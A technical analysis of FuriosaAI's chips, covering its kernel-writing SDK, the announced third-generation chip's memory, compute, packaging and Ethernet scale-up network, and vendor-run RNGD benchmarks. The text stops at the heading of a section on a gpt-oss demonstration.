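FuriosaAI's software development kit (SDK) includes two languages for writing kernels. In Tensor Contraction Language (TCL), which is based on Python, the programmer specifies which contractions to perform, and the compiler divides and schedules them.

The Virtual ISA is the lower-level interface that FuriosaAI promoted in its May 2026 announcement. An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the set of commands that a processor accepts, and a virtual one is a layer above the real commands. Programmers use the Virtual ISA from Rust. They still work with tensors, but they specify how each axis maps onto the hardware. For example, a programmer can spread a list of 2,048 numbers over 256 slices, with 8 numbers in each, and then choose the steps each slice carries out. One part of the program can load the next operands while another calculates.

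In the manual's introduction, FuriosaAI describes the software as an incomplete alpha build and tells users to consult its engineers before using it in production. The manual is mainly meant to help people guide AI agents that write the kernels. If agents become good at this, FuriosaAI will depend less on attracting human experts, but Nvidia's customers can use agents to write GPU kernels too.

### Do new models need hand-tuned kernels?

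FuriosaAI claims in *Furiosa Software* that new models run well "without hand-written kernels", whereas GPU teams have to tune kernels by hand for each model and tensor shape. The company's release notes support a narrower claim.

Earlier versions of the SDK automatically recorded the operations of a PyTorch model for the compiler. According to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa SDK 2026.3* (2026), the recording broke a matrix multiplication into smaller steps, and the compiler had to recognise them as a matrix multiplication again before it could optimise it. In June 2026, a month after the Broadcom announcement promoted automatic compilation from PyTorch, FuriosaAI introduced a library of kernels written in TCL. The next release, described in *Furiosa SDK Release 2026.4.0*, removed the old recording path completely.

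People write kernels for RNGD but leave most of the tuning to the compiler. Many models share building blocks, so a new model may need few or no new kernels. Users can compile a model themselves only if it belongs to a family that FuriosaAI already supports. Fine-tuned versions can usually reuse the original model's compiled kernels.

The promise to deploy new models "in days rather than months" is harder to reconcile with FuriosaAI's past releases. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and FuriosaAI's SDK added them in its June 2026 release. Other priorities may explain some of that delay, and TCL is supposed to make the next additions faster.

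Models also keep getting faster after their first release. Version 2026.4.0 raised tokens per watt by 2% to 138% across 18 models, with the largest gain for gpt-oss-120b, though FuriosaAI notes that the baseline includes some early beta measurements. The compiler's first plan can evidently be far from the best one, though many of the gains came from general improvements to the compiler and serving software, which help many models at once. One of these improvements relies on measurement instead of prediction. When a model first loads, the software spends a minute or two timing it on the chip, then uses the results to group users' requests better during decode. This raised gpt-oss-120b's throughput by a median of 23% in one set of tests.

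FuriosaAI supports a much wider range of models than it did in early 2025, when its *Supported Models* page covered mainly Llama-type models and the older GPT-J. The page now lists 29 models that FuriosaAI actively validates, including mixture-of-experts models and models that accept images. All 29 run and give correct results, but only 14 have passed the performance check. FuriosaAI still labels the performance of the other 15 "experimental". Most of those 15 are small models for search and ranking, but they also include K-EXAONE, the largest model on the list, with 236 billion weights. The list has no DeepSeek models, although the new chip is supposed to serve large mixture-of-experts models of that kind.

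## The chip's disclosed specifications and what they imply

FuriosaAI gave the first detailed figures for the new chip in September 2026, when vice president Cho Young-jin spoke at IP-SoC Day Korea, a conference on reusable circuit designs. 전 (2026) reported them in the ZDNet Korea article *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?*. The chip has two compute dies of nearly 850 mm² each, separate input/output dies and 12 stacks of HBM. TSMC will make it on its 2nm process, a detail FuriosaAI hadn't disclosed in May.

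| | RNGD | Third-generation chip | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 2 | 12 | 6× |
| Memory capacity | 48 GB | 576 GB | 12× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 48 TB/s | 32× |
| Peak calculation | 0.5 petaFLOPS (8-bit), about 1 (4-bit) | 32 petaFLOPS (number format not given) | 63× or 32× |

One petaFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations per second. All the figures for the new chip are targets for a design that nobody has manufactured yet, and the article gives none for power, on-chip memory or network bandwidth.

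Cho also said the chip is physically about eight times as large as RNGD. Its compute dies total about 1,700 mm², only 2.6 times the area of RNGD's single die (roughly 650 mm²), so Cho may have meant the whole package.

Before the talk, Mujtaba (2026) estimated the memory at 432 GB in *Korean AI Startup, Furiosa AI, Is Doubling Its Chip Production*, which calls the chip "Stork". The estimate assumed 36 GB for each of the 12 stacks in FuriosaAI's teaser image. Cho's total implies that each stack holds more than that.

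### How fast the memory has to be

Dividing by 12, each stack has to supply 48 GB and 4 TB/s. An HBM4 stack sends data over 2,048 connections, or pins, so the speed per pin is

$$\frac{4{,}000 \text{ GB/s} \times 8 \text{ bits per byte}}{2{,}048 \text{ pins}} \approx 15.6 \text{ Gb/s}$$

This is almost twice the speed in the HBM4 standard. JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, set that at up to 8 Gb/s per pin in a release carried by Business Wire. Memory makers have already gone well beyond it, especially with the next version, HBM4E:

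| Memory | Gb/s per pin | TB/s per stack | TB/s for 12 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 standard | 8 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Samsung HBM4, in tests | 11.7 | 3.0 | 36 |
| Samsung HBM4E, stable speed | 14 | 3.6 | 43 |
| FuriosaAI's target | 15.6 | 4.0 | 48 |
| HBM4E from Samsung or SK hynix, maximum | 16 | 4.1 | 49 |

The capacity fits either HBM4 or HBM4E. At a trade fair in June, SK hynix (2026) showed 48 GB stacks of both, with 16 layers for HBM4 and 12 for HBM4E. The bandwidth points to HBM4E, because even Samsung's fast HBM4 would give only 36 TB/s. However, FuriosaAI may not have made a final choice yet.

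Cho's figures exactly match SK hynix's announced 12-layer HBM4E stack, which Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, lists at 48 GB and 4 TB/s. But that bandwidth requires a speed of 16 Gb/s, which SK hynix describes as a maximum. Samsung (2026) likewise gives its HBM4E a stable speed of 14 Gb/s and a maximum of 16 Gb/s. The 48 TB/s therefore appears to be 12 times a stack's maximum advertised bandwidth, and the finished chip could easily fall short of it.

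In September 2026 Nvidia lowered the listed bandwidth of Rubin, its latest GPU, from 22 to 19.2 TB/s without explanation, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives the reported change as 11.7 to 9.6 Gb/s per pin. If FuriosaAI's chip lost the same share of its bandwidth as Rubin, about 13%, it would have 42 TB/s.

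Early figures can also turn out too low. Nvidia's first target for Rubin, in March 2025, was 13 TB/s, and even the reduced figure is almost 50% higher. But that target required less than the standard HBM4 speed, which left plenty of room for improvement, whereas FuriosaAI is starting near the top of the range.

FuriosaAI has until 2028 to obtain the memory, and development of HBM4E is progressing. Samsung's version passed Nvidia's qualification tests in late September 2026, according to a Korean report cited in Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie*. Passing those tests does not mean FuriosaAI will be able to buy enough of it.

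The capacity could also still change. Samsung plans 8-layer HBM4E stacks of 32 GB and 16-layer stacks of 64 GB, which would give the chip 384 or 768 GB. Nvidia is reportedly moving its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, from 12 layers to 8 because memory has become so expensive (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). If FuriosaAI did the same, the chip would lose a third of its capacity but could keep its bandwidth, since a shorter stack has the same number of pins.

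### "32 times" the calculation

전 gives the increase in calculation speed as 32-fold, which is correct only if RNGD runs at about 1 petaFLOPS, its rate for 4-bit numbers. RNGD is usually rated at 512 teraFLOPS, its rate for 8-bit numbers, and the new chip's 32 petaFLOPS would be 63 times that. So the new figure is very probably a 4-bit rate, and the 8-bit rate is probably about 16 petaFLOPS.

A 4-bit rating is relevant to real models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores most of its weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which RNGD supports in hardware, according to *퓨리오사AI, NPU ‘RNGD’ 양산 돌입··· ‘한국 넘어 세계시장 향한다’* (2026). But a chip usually reaches its full 4-bit speed only when both numbers in each multiplication have four bits. Many models multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit or 16-bit intermediate results. The smaller weights still reduce memory traffic, but the arithmetic may run at the slower rate.

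If the 32 petaFLOPS are 4-bit, compute and bandwidth have grown by the same factor since RNGD, and both chips can do roughly 670 4-bit operations for each byte they read. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs two operations per token, so about 170 tokens (more for a mixture-of-experts model) have to share a pass through the weights before compute becomes the limit. FuriosaAI has apparently kept RNGD's balance between prefill and decode instead of shifting it towards decode. If the figure were an 8-bit rate, the chip would have twice as much compute relative to its bandwidth as RNGD, which would mainly help prefill.

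The target is ambitious for the chip's area, since getting 32 times the computation from 2.6 times the silicon requires about 12 times as much per square millimetre. Moving from 5nm to 2nm might roughly double transistor density, and doubling RNGD's 1 GHz clock speed would double throughput again. FuriosaAI would need another threefold gain, for example from using more of the die for arithmetic or stacking a second layer of silicon. The target is probably achievable, since Nvidia rates Rubin, which also has two very large compute dies, at 50 petaFLOPS for 4-bit numbers, though that figure includes the speedup from skipping zeros.

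### A worked example with a very large model

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion weights, mostly in MXFP4, which take up about 1.56 TB according to Skymizer (2026), a Taiwanese maker of inference cards. The minimum number of chips is

$$\frac{1{,}560 \text{ GB}}{576 \text{ GB}} = 2.7, \text{ so } 3 \text{ chips}$$

The same weights would need 33 RNGD cards. Four full RNGD servers, with 32 cards and 1,536 GB between them, would just miss.

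Three of the new chips leave only 168 GB for the KV cache. If each user's cache took 5 GB, they could serve 33 users at once, or 11 per chip. A fourth chip would raise the free memory to 744 GB, enough for 148 users, or 37 per chip. Once the weights fit, all the memory on an additional chip can hold users' caches, so an operator would want more chips than the minimum.

The new chip would also be much faster for a single user. Take a model that reads 16 GB per token, which is about 32 billion 4-bit weights. By the bandwidth formula, one chip could make at most

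$$\frac{48{,}000 \text{ GB/s}}{16 \text{ GB}} = 3{,}000 \text{ passes per second}$$

RNGD's bandwidth would allow 94, and the new chip at 42 TB/s would manage about 2,600.

Four chips that each read a quarter of the weights could in theory make 12,000 passes per second, or one every 83 microseconds. But they also have to exchange results. If the model has 60 layers with two exchanges per layer, and each exchange takes 2 microseconds, the exchanges add 240 microseconds to every pass. That reduces the maximum to about 3,100 passes per second, hardly more than for one chip. At these memory speeds, network delay can easily matter more than memory speed.

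Bandwidth has also grown faster than capacity, which helps when many users share a chip. Reading the entire memory once takes 32 milliseconds on RNGD and would take 12 on the new chip. If the memory were full of weights and caches and all of it had to be read at every step, the new chip's bandwidth would allow each user 83 tokens per second, compared with 31 on RNGD.

### Two dies at the size limit

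A lithography machine prints a chip by projecting a pattern from a mask, called a reticle, onto one small part of the wafer at a time. The largest area it can print at once is about 858 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*. Each of FuriosaAI's compute dies comes within about 1% of this limit, so the company has to join two dies to get much more silicon. Two dies also provide more edge length, which makes it easier to place 12 memory stacks close to the arithmetic circuits.

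Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, with D of them per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A without any is

$$\text{yield} \approx e^{-AD}$$

At an assumed but plausible 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 43% of 850 mm² dies would be free of defects. Only 18% of 1,700 mm² dies would be, even if a machine could print dies that large. FuriosaAI can test the smaller dies before joining them and discard only the bad ones, so a chip made from two dies would need less than half as much silicon per working chip as one made from a single large die.

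Smaller dies would raise the yield further, to 65% at 425 mm², but the chip would need four of them and more connections between them. Communication between dies takes longer and uses more energy than communication within one, so FuriosaAI has accepted a lower yield to have fewer connections. If the design includes spare slices, a defect in one slice won't ruin the die, and FuriosaAI can recover some of the lost yield.

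The split will also put some slices on the other side of a slower connection, and the compiler will have to place tensors so that they cross it as rarely as possible.

### Broadcom's 3.5D packaging

Most large AI chips today use 2.5D packaging, in which dies and memory stacks sit next to each other on an interposer, a thin, densely wired layer. In 3D packaging, one die sits on top of another. Broadcom's 3.5D XDSiP platform, which it used for Fujitsu's processor, combines the two by placing stacks of logic dies next to HBM on an interposer.

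The platform can hold up to 12 HBM stacks and more than 6,000 mm² of silicon, according to Broadcom (2024). Tom's Hardware reports that the interposer measures at most about 4,700 mm², but stacking allows the total silicon area to exceed this. Broadcom's lead product has four compute dies, one input/output die and six HBM stacks.

Every die has its transistors and wiring on one side, called its face. In the older face-to-back method, signals from one die pass through the body of another along vertical wires. Broadcom turns the upper die over so that the two faces meet, then bonds their copper contacts directly, without solder. It claims that this allows seven times as many signal connections in a given area as face-to-back stacking, and that the links between dies use a tenth of the power of links between dies placed side by side. The saving applies only to the links, so if they used 100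 watts of a 2,000-watt chip's power, the total would fall by 90 watts, or 4.5%.

FuriosaAI hasn't confirmed that it will use XDSiP. In its May release, it mentions only Broadcom's "advanced packaging capabilities". The main reason to expect XDSiP is the number of memory stacks, since Broadcom wrote in 2024 that 2.5D packages hold up to 8 and XDSiP up to 12.

But the compute dies can fit side by side, without stacking. If each memory stack takes up 150 mm², the 12 stacks and two compute dies cover about 3,500 mm² of the largest interposer, leaving about 1,200 mm² for the input/output dies and the gaps. Cho called the approach "Big Die" and described two large dies arranged symmetrically in the centre, but didn't mention a second layer. The public description fits a flat layout at least as well as a stacked one.

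Early articles by Converge Digest and ServerNews mention "dual-layer HBM4/4E memory". The phrase may have described stacked compute dies and been applied to the memory by mistake, or it may be a garbled reference to the two memory generations in "HBM4/4E". It could also mean a system with two levels of memory, HBM and a larger, slower one, since ServerNews also writes that FuriosaAI is concentrating on moving data between HBM and DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory. However, twelve normal HBM4E stacks account for all of the 576 GB, so the phrase isn't good evidence of extra memory in the package.

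### Assembly, heat and power

A package with so many parts is risky to assemble. If the chip has two compute dies, two input/output dies and 12 memory stacks, and each of these 16 parts is attached successfully 99% of the time, 15% of the packages will have at least one fault. Some faults would ruin the whole package, including hundreds of gigabytes of expensive memory. Large packages can also bend and break connections as they warm up, because their materials expand by different amounts. If FuriosaAI stacks the compute dies, a bad bond could waste two of them, and heat from the die further from the cooler would have to pass through the other.

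The memory alone will produce a lot of heat. At 3 picojoules per bit, roughly in line with recent HBM, delivering 48 TB/s (384 trillion bits per second) takes about 1,150 watts, more than six RNGD cards use. Samsung says its HBM4E is 16% more energy-efficient than its HBM4, but at 16 Gb/s it also moves 37% more data, so a stack at full speed would still use about 18% more power. HBM is sensitive to heat, and here it sits next to the compute dies. SK hynix has improved heat dissipation by 17% over HBM4, according to The Korea Times (2026), which would roughly offset an 18% increase in power.

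FuriosaAI hasn't published a power figure for the chip. Matching its bandwidth and peak compute would take 32 RNGD cards, which have a combined rating of 5,760 watts. The new chip would have to draw no more than 2,880 watts to double RNGD's peak performance per watt, and no more than 1,920 to triple it. Even 1,920 watts is more than ten times what a single RNGD card is rated for, so the chip will almost certainly need liquid cooling. FuriosaAI would then lose air cooling, one of RNGD's main selling points.

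## Connecting hundreds of chips with Ethernet

FuriosaAI's largest current system is a server with eight RNGD cards. Each card has 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0, according to LeMagIT, or about 63 GB/s in each direction. To reach a card in another server, data would have to cross PCIe to a network adapter, travel over the network and cross PCIe again at the other end.

FuriosaAI's *Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* lists 384 GB of total memory for the eight cards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight mixture-of-experts model from 2024, has 671 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it needs 671 GB and doesn't fit. Two of the new chips could hold it. The main reason to connect hundreds, as FuriosaAI now plans, is to serve more users at higher speed.

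### Why every chip has to reach every other

Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts, and at each of these layers the model picks 8 of them for each token. If the experts are on different chips, the chip that handles a token has to send it to as many as eight others and collect their results before it can start the next layer. Other tokens go to other experts, so with a large batch nearly every chip sends data to every other chip, a pattern called all-to-all traffic.

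DeepSeek accepts this traffic in exchange for better use of memory. For decode, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a unit of 320 GPUs, each holding a single expert per layer. Some hold copies of the busiest experts, or of a "shared" expert that processes every token. Each GPU therefore reads only one expert's weights per layer and can apply them to tokens from users across the whole unit.

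The network also influenced the model's design. DeepSeek's GPUs had 200 GB/s links within a server but only 50 GB/s links between servers. DeepSeek therefore grouped the experts by server and limited each token to four servers, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). With equally fast links between hundreds of chips, a developer wouldn't need this limit.

### How much traffic one token causes

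DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, and 58 of its 61 layers have experts. The chips send each number out as one byte and return each result as two bytes, since the results need more precision. The traffic per token is

$$7{,}168 \times 8 \text{ experts} \times (1 + 2) \text{ bytes} \times 58 \text{ layers} \approx 10 \text{ MB}$$

FuriosaAI hasn't disclosed the link speed of the new chip. If it were 200 GB/s in each direction, the limit would be

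$$\frac{200 \text{ GB/s}}{10 \text{ MB per token}} \approx 20{,}000 \text{ tokens per second per chip}$$

This assumes that all eight experts are on other chips, every chip has its own copy of the shared expert, traffic is spread evenly, links are always full and packet headers take no space. DeepSeek also sends tokens to the shared expert over the network, which would lower the limit to about 17,800. In practice, links are never completely full. Zhao and colleagues could use only about 160 GB/s of their 200 GB/s links, and that utilization alone would lower the limit to 16,000.

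A 200 GB/s link would be enough for long agent sessions but a serious bottleneck for short chats, because each chip can serve more users at once when their histories are shorter, and so needs more network bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 KB of KV cache per token, so a 50,000-token history takes 3.5 GB. One of the new chips could hold about 160 such histories, ignoring the weights, which take up little of each chip's memory when hundreds of chips share them. At the targeted memory bandwidth of 48 TB/s, the chip could read its whole memory 83 times per second and produce about 13,000 tokens per second, which would need 130 GB/s of network bandwidth. With 10,000-token histories, it could serve 800 users and produce 66,000 tokens per second, which would need 660 GB/s.

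Zhao and colleagues did a similar calculation of how fast a single user could receive tokens, with one expert and 32 tokens on each chip. The maximum was 67 tokens per second with 50 GB/s links and about 1,200 with the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The same formula gives about 270 for 200 GB/s links. These theoretical limits leave out fixed delays, which matter more as links get faster. At 900 GB/s, sending the data out and back takes 6.7 microseconds per layer, so a fixed delay of 2 microseconds would add 30% to that time.

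### How Scale-Up Ethernet works

Ordinary Ethernet has long headers and can drop packets when a switch is overloaded. ServerNews named Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE) as the new chip's network. Broadcom's *Scale Up Ethernet Framework* (2025) describes how SUE is meant to fix both problems.

SUE moves data with commands that let one chip write to another's memory, read from it, or update a value there in a single uninterruptible step. The program on the receiving chip doesn't have to take part. A circuit block on the sending chip sorts the commands by destination and packs those for the same chip into one packet of up to 4,096 bytes. It never delays a command to wait for more, so packing saves space without adding delay. The block then adds a sequence number and a checksum, which the receiving chip uses to detect missing or damaged packets.

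The shortest SUE network headers take 6 or 12 bytes. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) compares the total overhead for a 256-byte transfer. Useful data makes up 77% of the packet with RoCEv2, the usual method for moving data directly between servers' memories over Ethernet, and at most 90% to 92% with SUE. The advantage nearly disappears in large packets. With 4,096 bytes of data, the same overheads would leave about 98% and 99%. Since DeepSeek-V3 sends at least 7,168 bytes per token to each expert, short headers would help its expert traffic much less than they help small messages, such as signals that a result is ready.

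Two further features deal with lost data:

- **Link-level retry** repairs errors on a single cable. The sender keeps a copy of each packet until the device at the other end confirms it. If packet 2 of 3 arrives damaged, the receiver rejects it and discards packet 3, and the sender repeats both. The original chip doesn't have to notice the loss and send the data across the whole network again.
- **Credit-based flow control** prevents overflow. The receiver grants credits according to its free buffer space, and the sender transmits only when it has credits, as Kalkunte and Khamisy (2025), in *Tomahawk Ultra*, describe.

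Credits prevent packet loss, but chips may still have to wait to send data. If many chips send tokens to the same expert at once, its link fills up and the senders have to pause. DeepSeek reduces this problem by making copies of busy experts, and FuriosaAI would probably need to do something similar in its software.

Broadcom designed SUE to connect up to 1,024 accelerators with a single switch between any two of them, and aims for a round trip of under 2 microseconds. In that time, the signal passes through the switch twice, at 250 nanoseconds per pass, and travels through up to 40 metres of cable, at roughly 5 nanoseconds per metre. These delays add up to about 700 nanoseconds, which leaves 1.3 microseconds for the circuits on the two chips. DeepSeek-V3 needs 58 round trips per token, or 116 microseconds. This is about 1% of the 12 milliseconds that the new chip would need to read its full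 memory, but it would matter a lot for a service that gives a few users thousands of tokens per second.

SUE leaves a fair amount of work to the chip designer. Broadcom specifies how commands travel but mostly not what they mean, and the accelerator has to handle address translation and memory protection. If a chip has several SUE blocks, its own hardware or software must also divide the traffic between them. FuriosaAI has relevant experience because its compiler already plans data movement between the slices of one chip, but traffic to experts is harder to plan because the experts are selected while the model runs.

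The specification has also kept changing. Broadcom contributed SUE to the Open Compute Project, an industry group for shared hardware designs, in September 2025, according to Synopsys' *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI*. The group published the first full version of a successor, SUE-T, in October 2026. FuriosaAI hasn't said whether it will use SUE or SUE-T.

### How many chips one layer of switches can join

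Broadcom sells two switch chips that could connect the accelerators:

| | Tomahawk Ultra | Tomahawk 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 51.2 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s |
| Latency | Under 250 ns | No figure at launch in TechInsights' account |
| Ports at 200 Gb/s | 256 | 512 |
| Ports at 800 Gb/s | 64 | 128 |

The Ultra's latency is Broadcom's own figure, from Kalkunte and Khamisy's talk. The Ultra can also process 77 billion small packets per second and do some calculations inside the switch, such as adding up partial results from many chips. These calculations help when chips split a single matrix multiplication, but they help less with expert traffic, where most of the data goes to different places. TechInsights' *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ushers in the Terabit Ethernet Era* (2025) focuses on capacity. Tomahawk 6 can also have 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s each, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched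 for 1.6TbE Generation*.

In a single-layer network, each accelerator connects to every switch, so the number of ports per switch limits the number of accelerators. An accelerator with 200 GB/s (1,600 Gb/s) of bandwidth could use eight 200 Gb/s ports, each connected to a different switch. Eight Tomahawk Ultras could then connect 256 accelerators, and eight Tomahawk 6 chips could connect 512. With 800 Gb/s ports, two Tomahawk 6 chips would be enough, but they could connect only 128 accelerators.

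More bandwidth per accelerator requires more switches. In an example from Broadcom's specification, twelve 64-port switches give each of 64 accelerators 1,200 GB/s. Connecting 256 accelerators at that speed would take 48 Tomahawk Ultras or 24 Tomahawk 6 chips. Existing switches could therefore realistically connect hundreds of chips in one layer, though the cost depends heavily on the undisclosed link speed.

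An operator that needs more ports can add a second layer of switches. Many messages then pass through three switches instead of one, which raises the switch delay from 250 to 750 nanoseconds. Traffic can also become congested between the layers, and Xu and colleagues describe congestion control for networks with several layers as future work in SUE-T.

Distance could be a bigger problem than port count. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, 256 of them would use over 500 kilowatts, which may well require several racks. Xu and colleagues say simple copper cables can't span the usual distance between racks at 200 Gb/s per lane. Optical cables can, but they use more power and, according to some reports, have failure rates up to 100 times higher.

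The Register has suggested that FuriosaAI's system will use Tomahawk 6, but this is an inference, since FuriosaAI's release mentions only Broadcom's Ethernet switches. The inference is reasonable because Broadcom's launch text, in insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025), mentions planned deployments of more than 100,000 accelerators that use the switch for both scale-up and scale-out. But the Tomahawk Ultra would also be suitable, and by 2028 Broadcom may have a successor to Tomahawk 6 with twice the capacity. The Next Platform already expected that doubling when Tomahawk 6 came out, in *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*.

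### Ethernet, NVLink and UALink

The main alternative to Ethernet is NVLink, Nvidia's own network for its GPUs. A third option, UALink, comes from an industry consortium that wants an open equivalent.

| | Scale-Up Ethernet | NVLink | UALink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Broadcom, then the Open Compute Project | Nvidia | UALink Consortium |
| Status in late 2026 | Public specification, some products | Widely deployed | Public specification, products emerging |
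| Accelerators in one switch layer | Up to 1,024 on paper | 72 in the NVL72 | Up to 1,024 on paper |

The best argument for Ethernet is that buyers have a choice of suppliers. Cisco and Nvidia compete with Broadcom in Ethernet switches. The Next Platform reports that all the big AI companies want to move away from InfiniBand, a scale-out network that Nvidia controls. A Broadcom manager told Techstrong IT that operators can also reuse their existing management tools. FuriosaAI's customers would still depend partly on Broadcom, because it supplies the Ethernet circuits in the chip. SUE can run over standard Ethernet switches, but other suppliers' switches may not support the shortest headers, link-level retry or credits.

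Broadcom also says that the Tomahawk Ultra can connect four times as many processors as Nvidia's NVLink switch. This is less impressive when bandwidth is considered. A single Tomahawk Ultra connecting 256 accelerators gives each only 25 GB/s, so matching the 900 GB/s per accelerator of Nvidia's NVL72 would take 36 switches.

NVLink's main advantage is that it already works at scale. Nvidia designs the GPU, the switch and the software together, and GPU programs can start transfers without going through the server's main processor. FuriosaAI will have to build much of the equivalent software. But *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) points out that NVLink is tied to one company's platform. Nvidia has begun to open it to other firms' accelerators, but by using it, FuriosaAI would depend on its largest competitor.

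UALink offers memory-style commands similar to SUE's but defines them more fully, so that accelerators from different makers can share a network. That compatibility would help FuriosaAI little, because its system will contain only its own chips. UALink also sends data in 640-byte units. Several messages can share a unit, but a 256-byte message sent alone fills only 40% of one. SUE was the obvious choice because Broadcom was already a partner and Ethernet switches were already on sale.

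There is little independent evidence on how SUE and NVLink compare in practice. Counterpoint Research says SUE has higher latency and lower bandwidth than NVLink, but it describes SUE as working through a separate network card, whereas Broadcom's specification puts it on the accelerator. Xu and colleagues compare many networks, but their latency figures mix measurements, estimates and published specifications. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that RoCE had consistently higher latency than InfiniBand, though they thought Broadcom's shorter headers and planned low-latency switches could help close the gap.

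In any of these networks, chips that reach an exchange early must wait for the slowest. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) analysed about 300,000 exchanges between Nvidia GPUs during the fine-tuning of four language models. GPUs with identical work often reached the same exchange hundreds of microseconds apart. In a group of eight GPUs that split each layer between them, waiting could take up nearly 40% of communication time. For expert traffic in a small DeepSeek model, the median GPU spent over 60% of its communication time waiting.

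The wait grows with the number of chips, and more bandwidth doesn't shorten it. Devraj and colleagues estimate that keeping communication below 12% of each step in a 72-GPU system takes 3.3 times as much bandwidth as ordinary simulations predict. Decode steps are much shorter than training steps, so the delays in inference should be smaller in absolute terms. A system with hundreds of chips could still lose a lot of time to them.

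FuriosaAI might do better than Nvidia here. Devraj and colleagues attribute 78% of the waiting to differences in how long the same matrix multiplications take on different GPUs, possibly because GPUs adjust their clock speeds automatically. FuriosaAI's Tensor Contraction Processor has fairly predictable execution times, so the chips might reach each exchange at closer to the same time. That wouldn't help with uneven demand for experts, and FuriosaAI can't yet test the idea with hundreds of chips.

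## Measured performance and deployments of the current chip

RNGD is the only chip FuriosaAI has built for language models, so its record is the only direct evidence for the efficiency the company promises from the new chip. TSMC makes RNGD on a 5nm process. Each card is rated at 180 watts and has 48 GB of HBM3 with 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth and a peak speed of 512 teraFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, according to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*.

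FuriosaAI rates a full eight-card server at 3 kW. The cards account for 1.44 kW of that, and the rest covers the fans, the two AMD processors that Dong-A Ilbo lists, and other parts. Efficiency figures can therefore differ a lot depending on whether a test measures the power of the cards alone or the whole server.

The main published tests all come from FuriosaAI or its partners:

| Test | Model and number format | RNGD cards | Load | Compared with | Who measured |
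|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG trial, 2025 | EXAONE 3.5 32B, format not given | 4 | One user, 4K or 32K context | Probably Nvidia A100 | LG AI Research |
| OpenAI event, September 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, mostly 4-bit | 2 | Small batch, tuned for one user | Nothing | FuriosaAI |
| Users per kilowatt, April 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | 4 | Batches of 8 to 64 | 4 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | FuriosaAI |
| White paper, August 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | 4 | Up to 256 requests at once | 4 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | FuriosaAI and Lablup |

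### LG's trial

LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE models, tested RNGD for about eight months, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE Adopts FuriosaAI Chip, Signals Shift from GPU*. In July 2025, FuriosaAI reported that four RNGD cards generated 60 tokens per second for a single user with a 4K context window and 50 with a 32K window.

The four cards can together read 6,000 GB/s. The model has 32 billion weights, so the bandwidth formula gives these limits:

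| Size of each weight | Weights read per token | Maximum tokens/s | Share reached at 4K | Share reached at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 32 GB | 188 | 32% | 27% |
| 16 bits | 64 GB | 94 | 64% | 53% |

FuriosaAI didn't say which weight format LG used. With 16-bit weights, 64% would be a respectable result for four cards that exchange data over PCIe. If the weights were 8-bit, reading them would have taken only about a third of the time.

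At 60 tokens per second, each token takes 16.7 milliseconds. Reading 16-bit weights would take 10.7 milliseconds, leaving 6 for everything else. If the model has 64 layers and the cards exchange results twice per layer, each exchange took at most 47 microseconds, or 89 with 8-bit weights. The actual times are probably well below these limits, because the remaining time also includes calculation, cache reads and delays from inefficient memory access. But Broadcom's target for Scale-Up Ethernet is a round trip of under 2 microseconds, so the new system needs a very different network from the one LG tested.

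FuriosaAI also reported that RNGD delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of LG's "GPU-based solution", without naming the GPU. It was almost certainly the A100, because FuriosaAI's current product page gives LG's gain as 2.3 times "vs. A100". Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and it has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point calculations. The comparison was useful to LG if it was replacing A100s, but it is weak support for a claim about "state-of-the-art GPUs". FuriosaAI's own researchers, using a different model, found an advantage of only 46% over the H100, which is one generation newer than the A100.

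For the trial, FuriosaAI first reported that an RNGD rack produced 3.75 times as many tokens as a GPU rack with the same power limit. Its later *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference* gives 3.5 times. If both racks used all their available power, the rack ratio should match the per-watt ratio of 2.25. The GPU rack may have left some power unused, since racks hold only whole servers. The baseline may also have been different. FuriosaAI's server datasheet uses the same 3.5 figure to compare five RNGD servers with a single H100 server.

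LG AI Research wasn't a fully independent tester. According to LG (2023), it became FuriosaAI's partner in June 2023, when the two agreed that LG's feedback would go into RNGD's design, development and production. They also planned to sell RNGD servers to companies that use EXAONE. Still, LG was testing its own models for its own services, so a bad choice would have hurt LG itself.

### The gpt-oss demonstration

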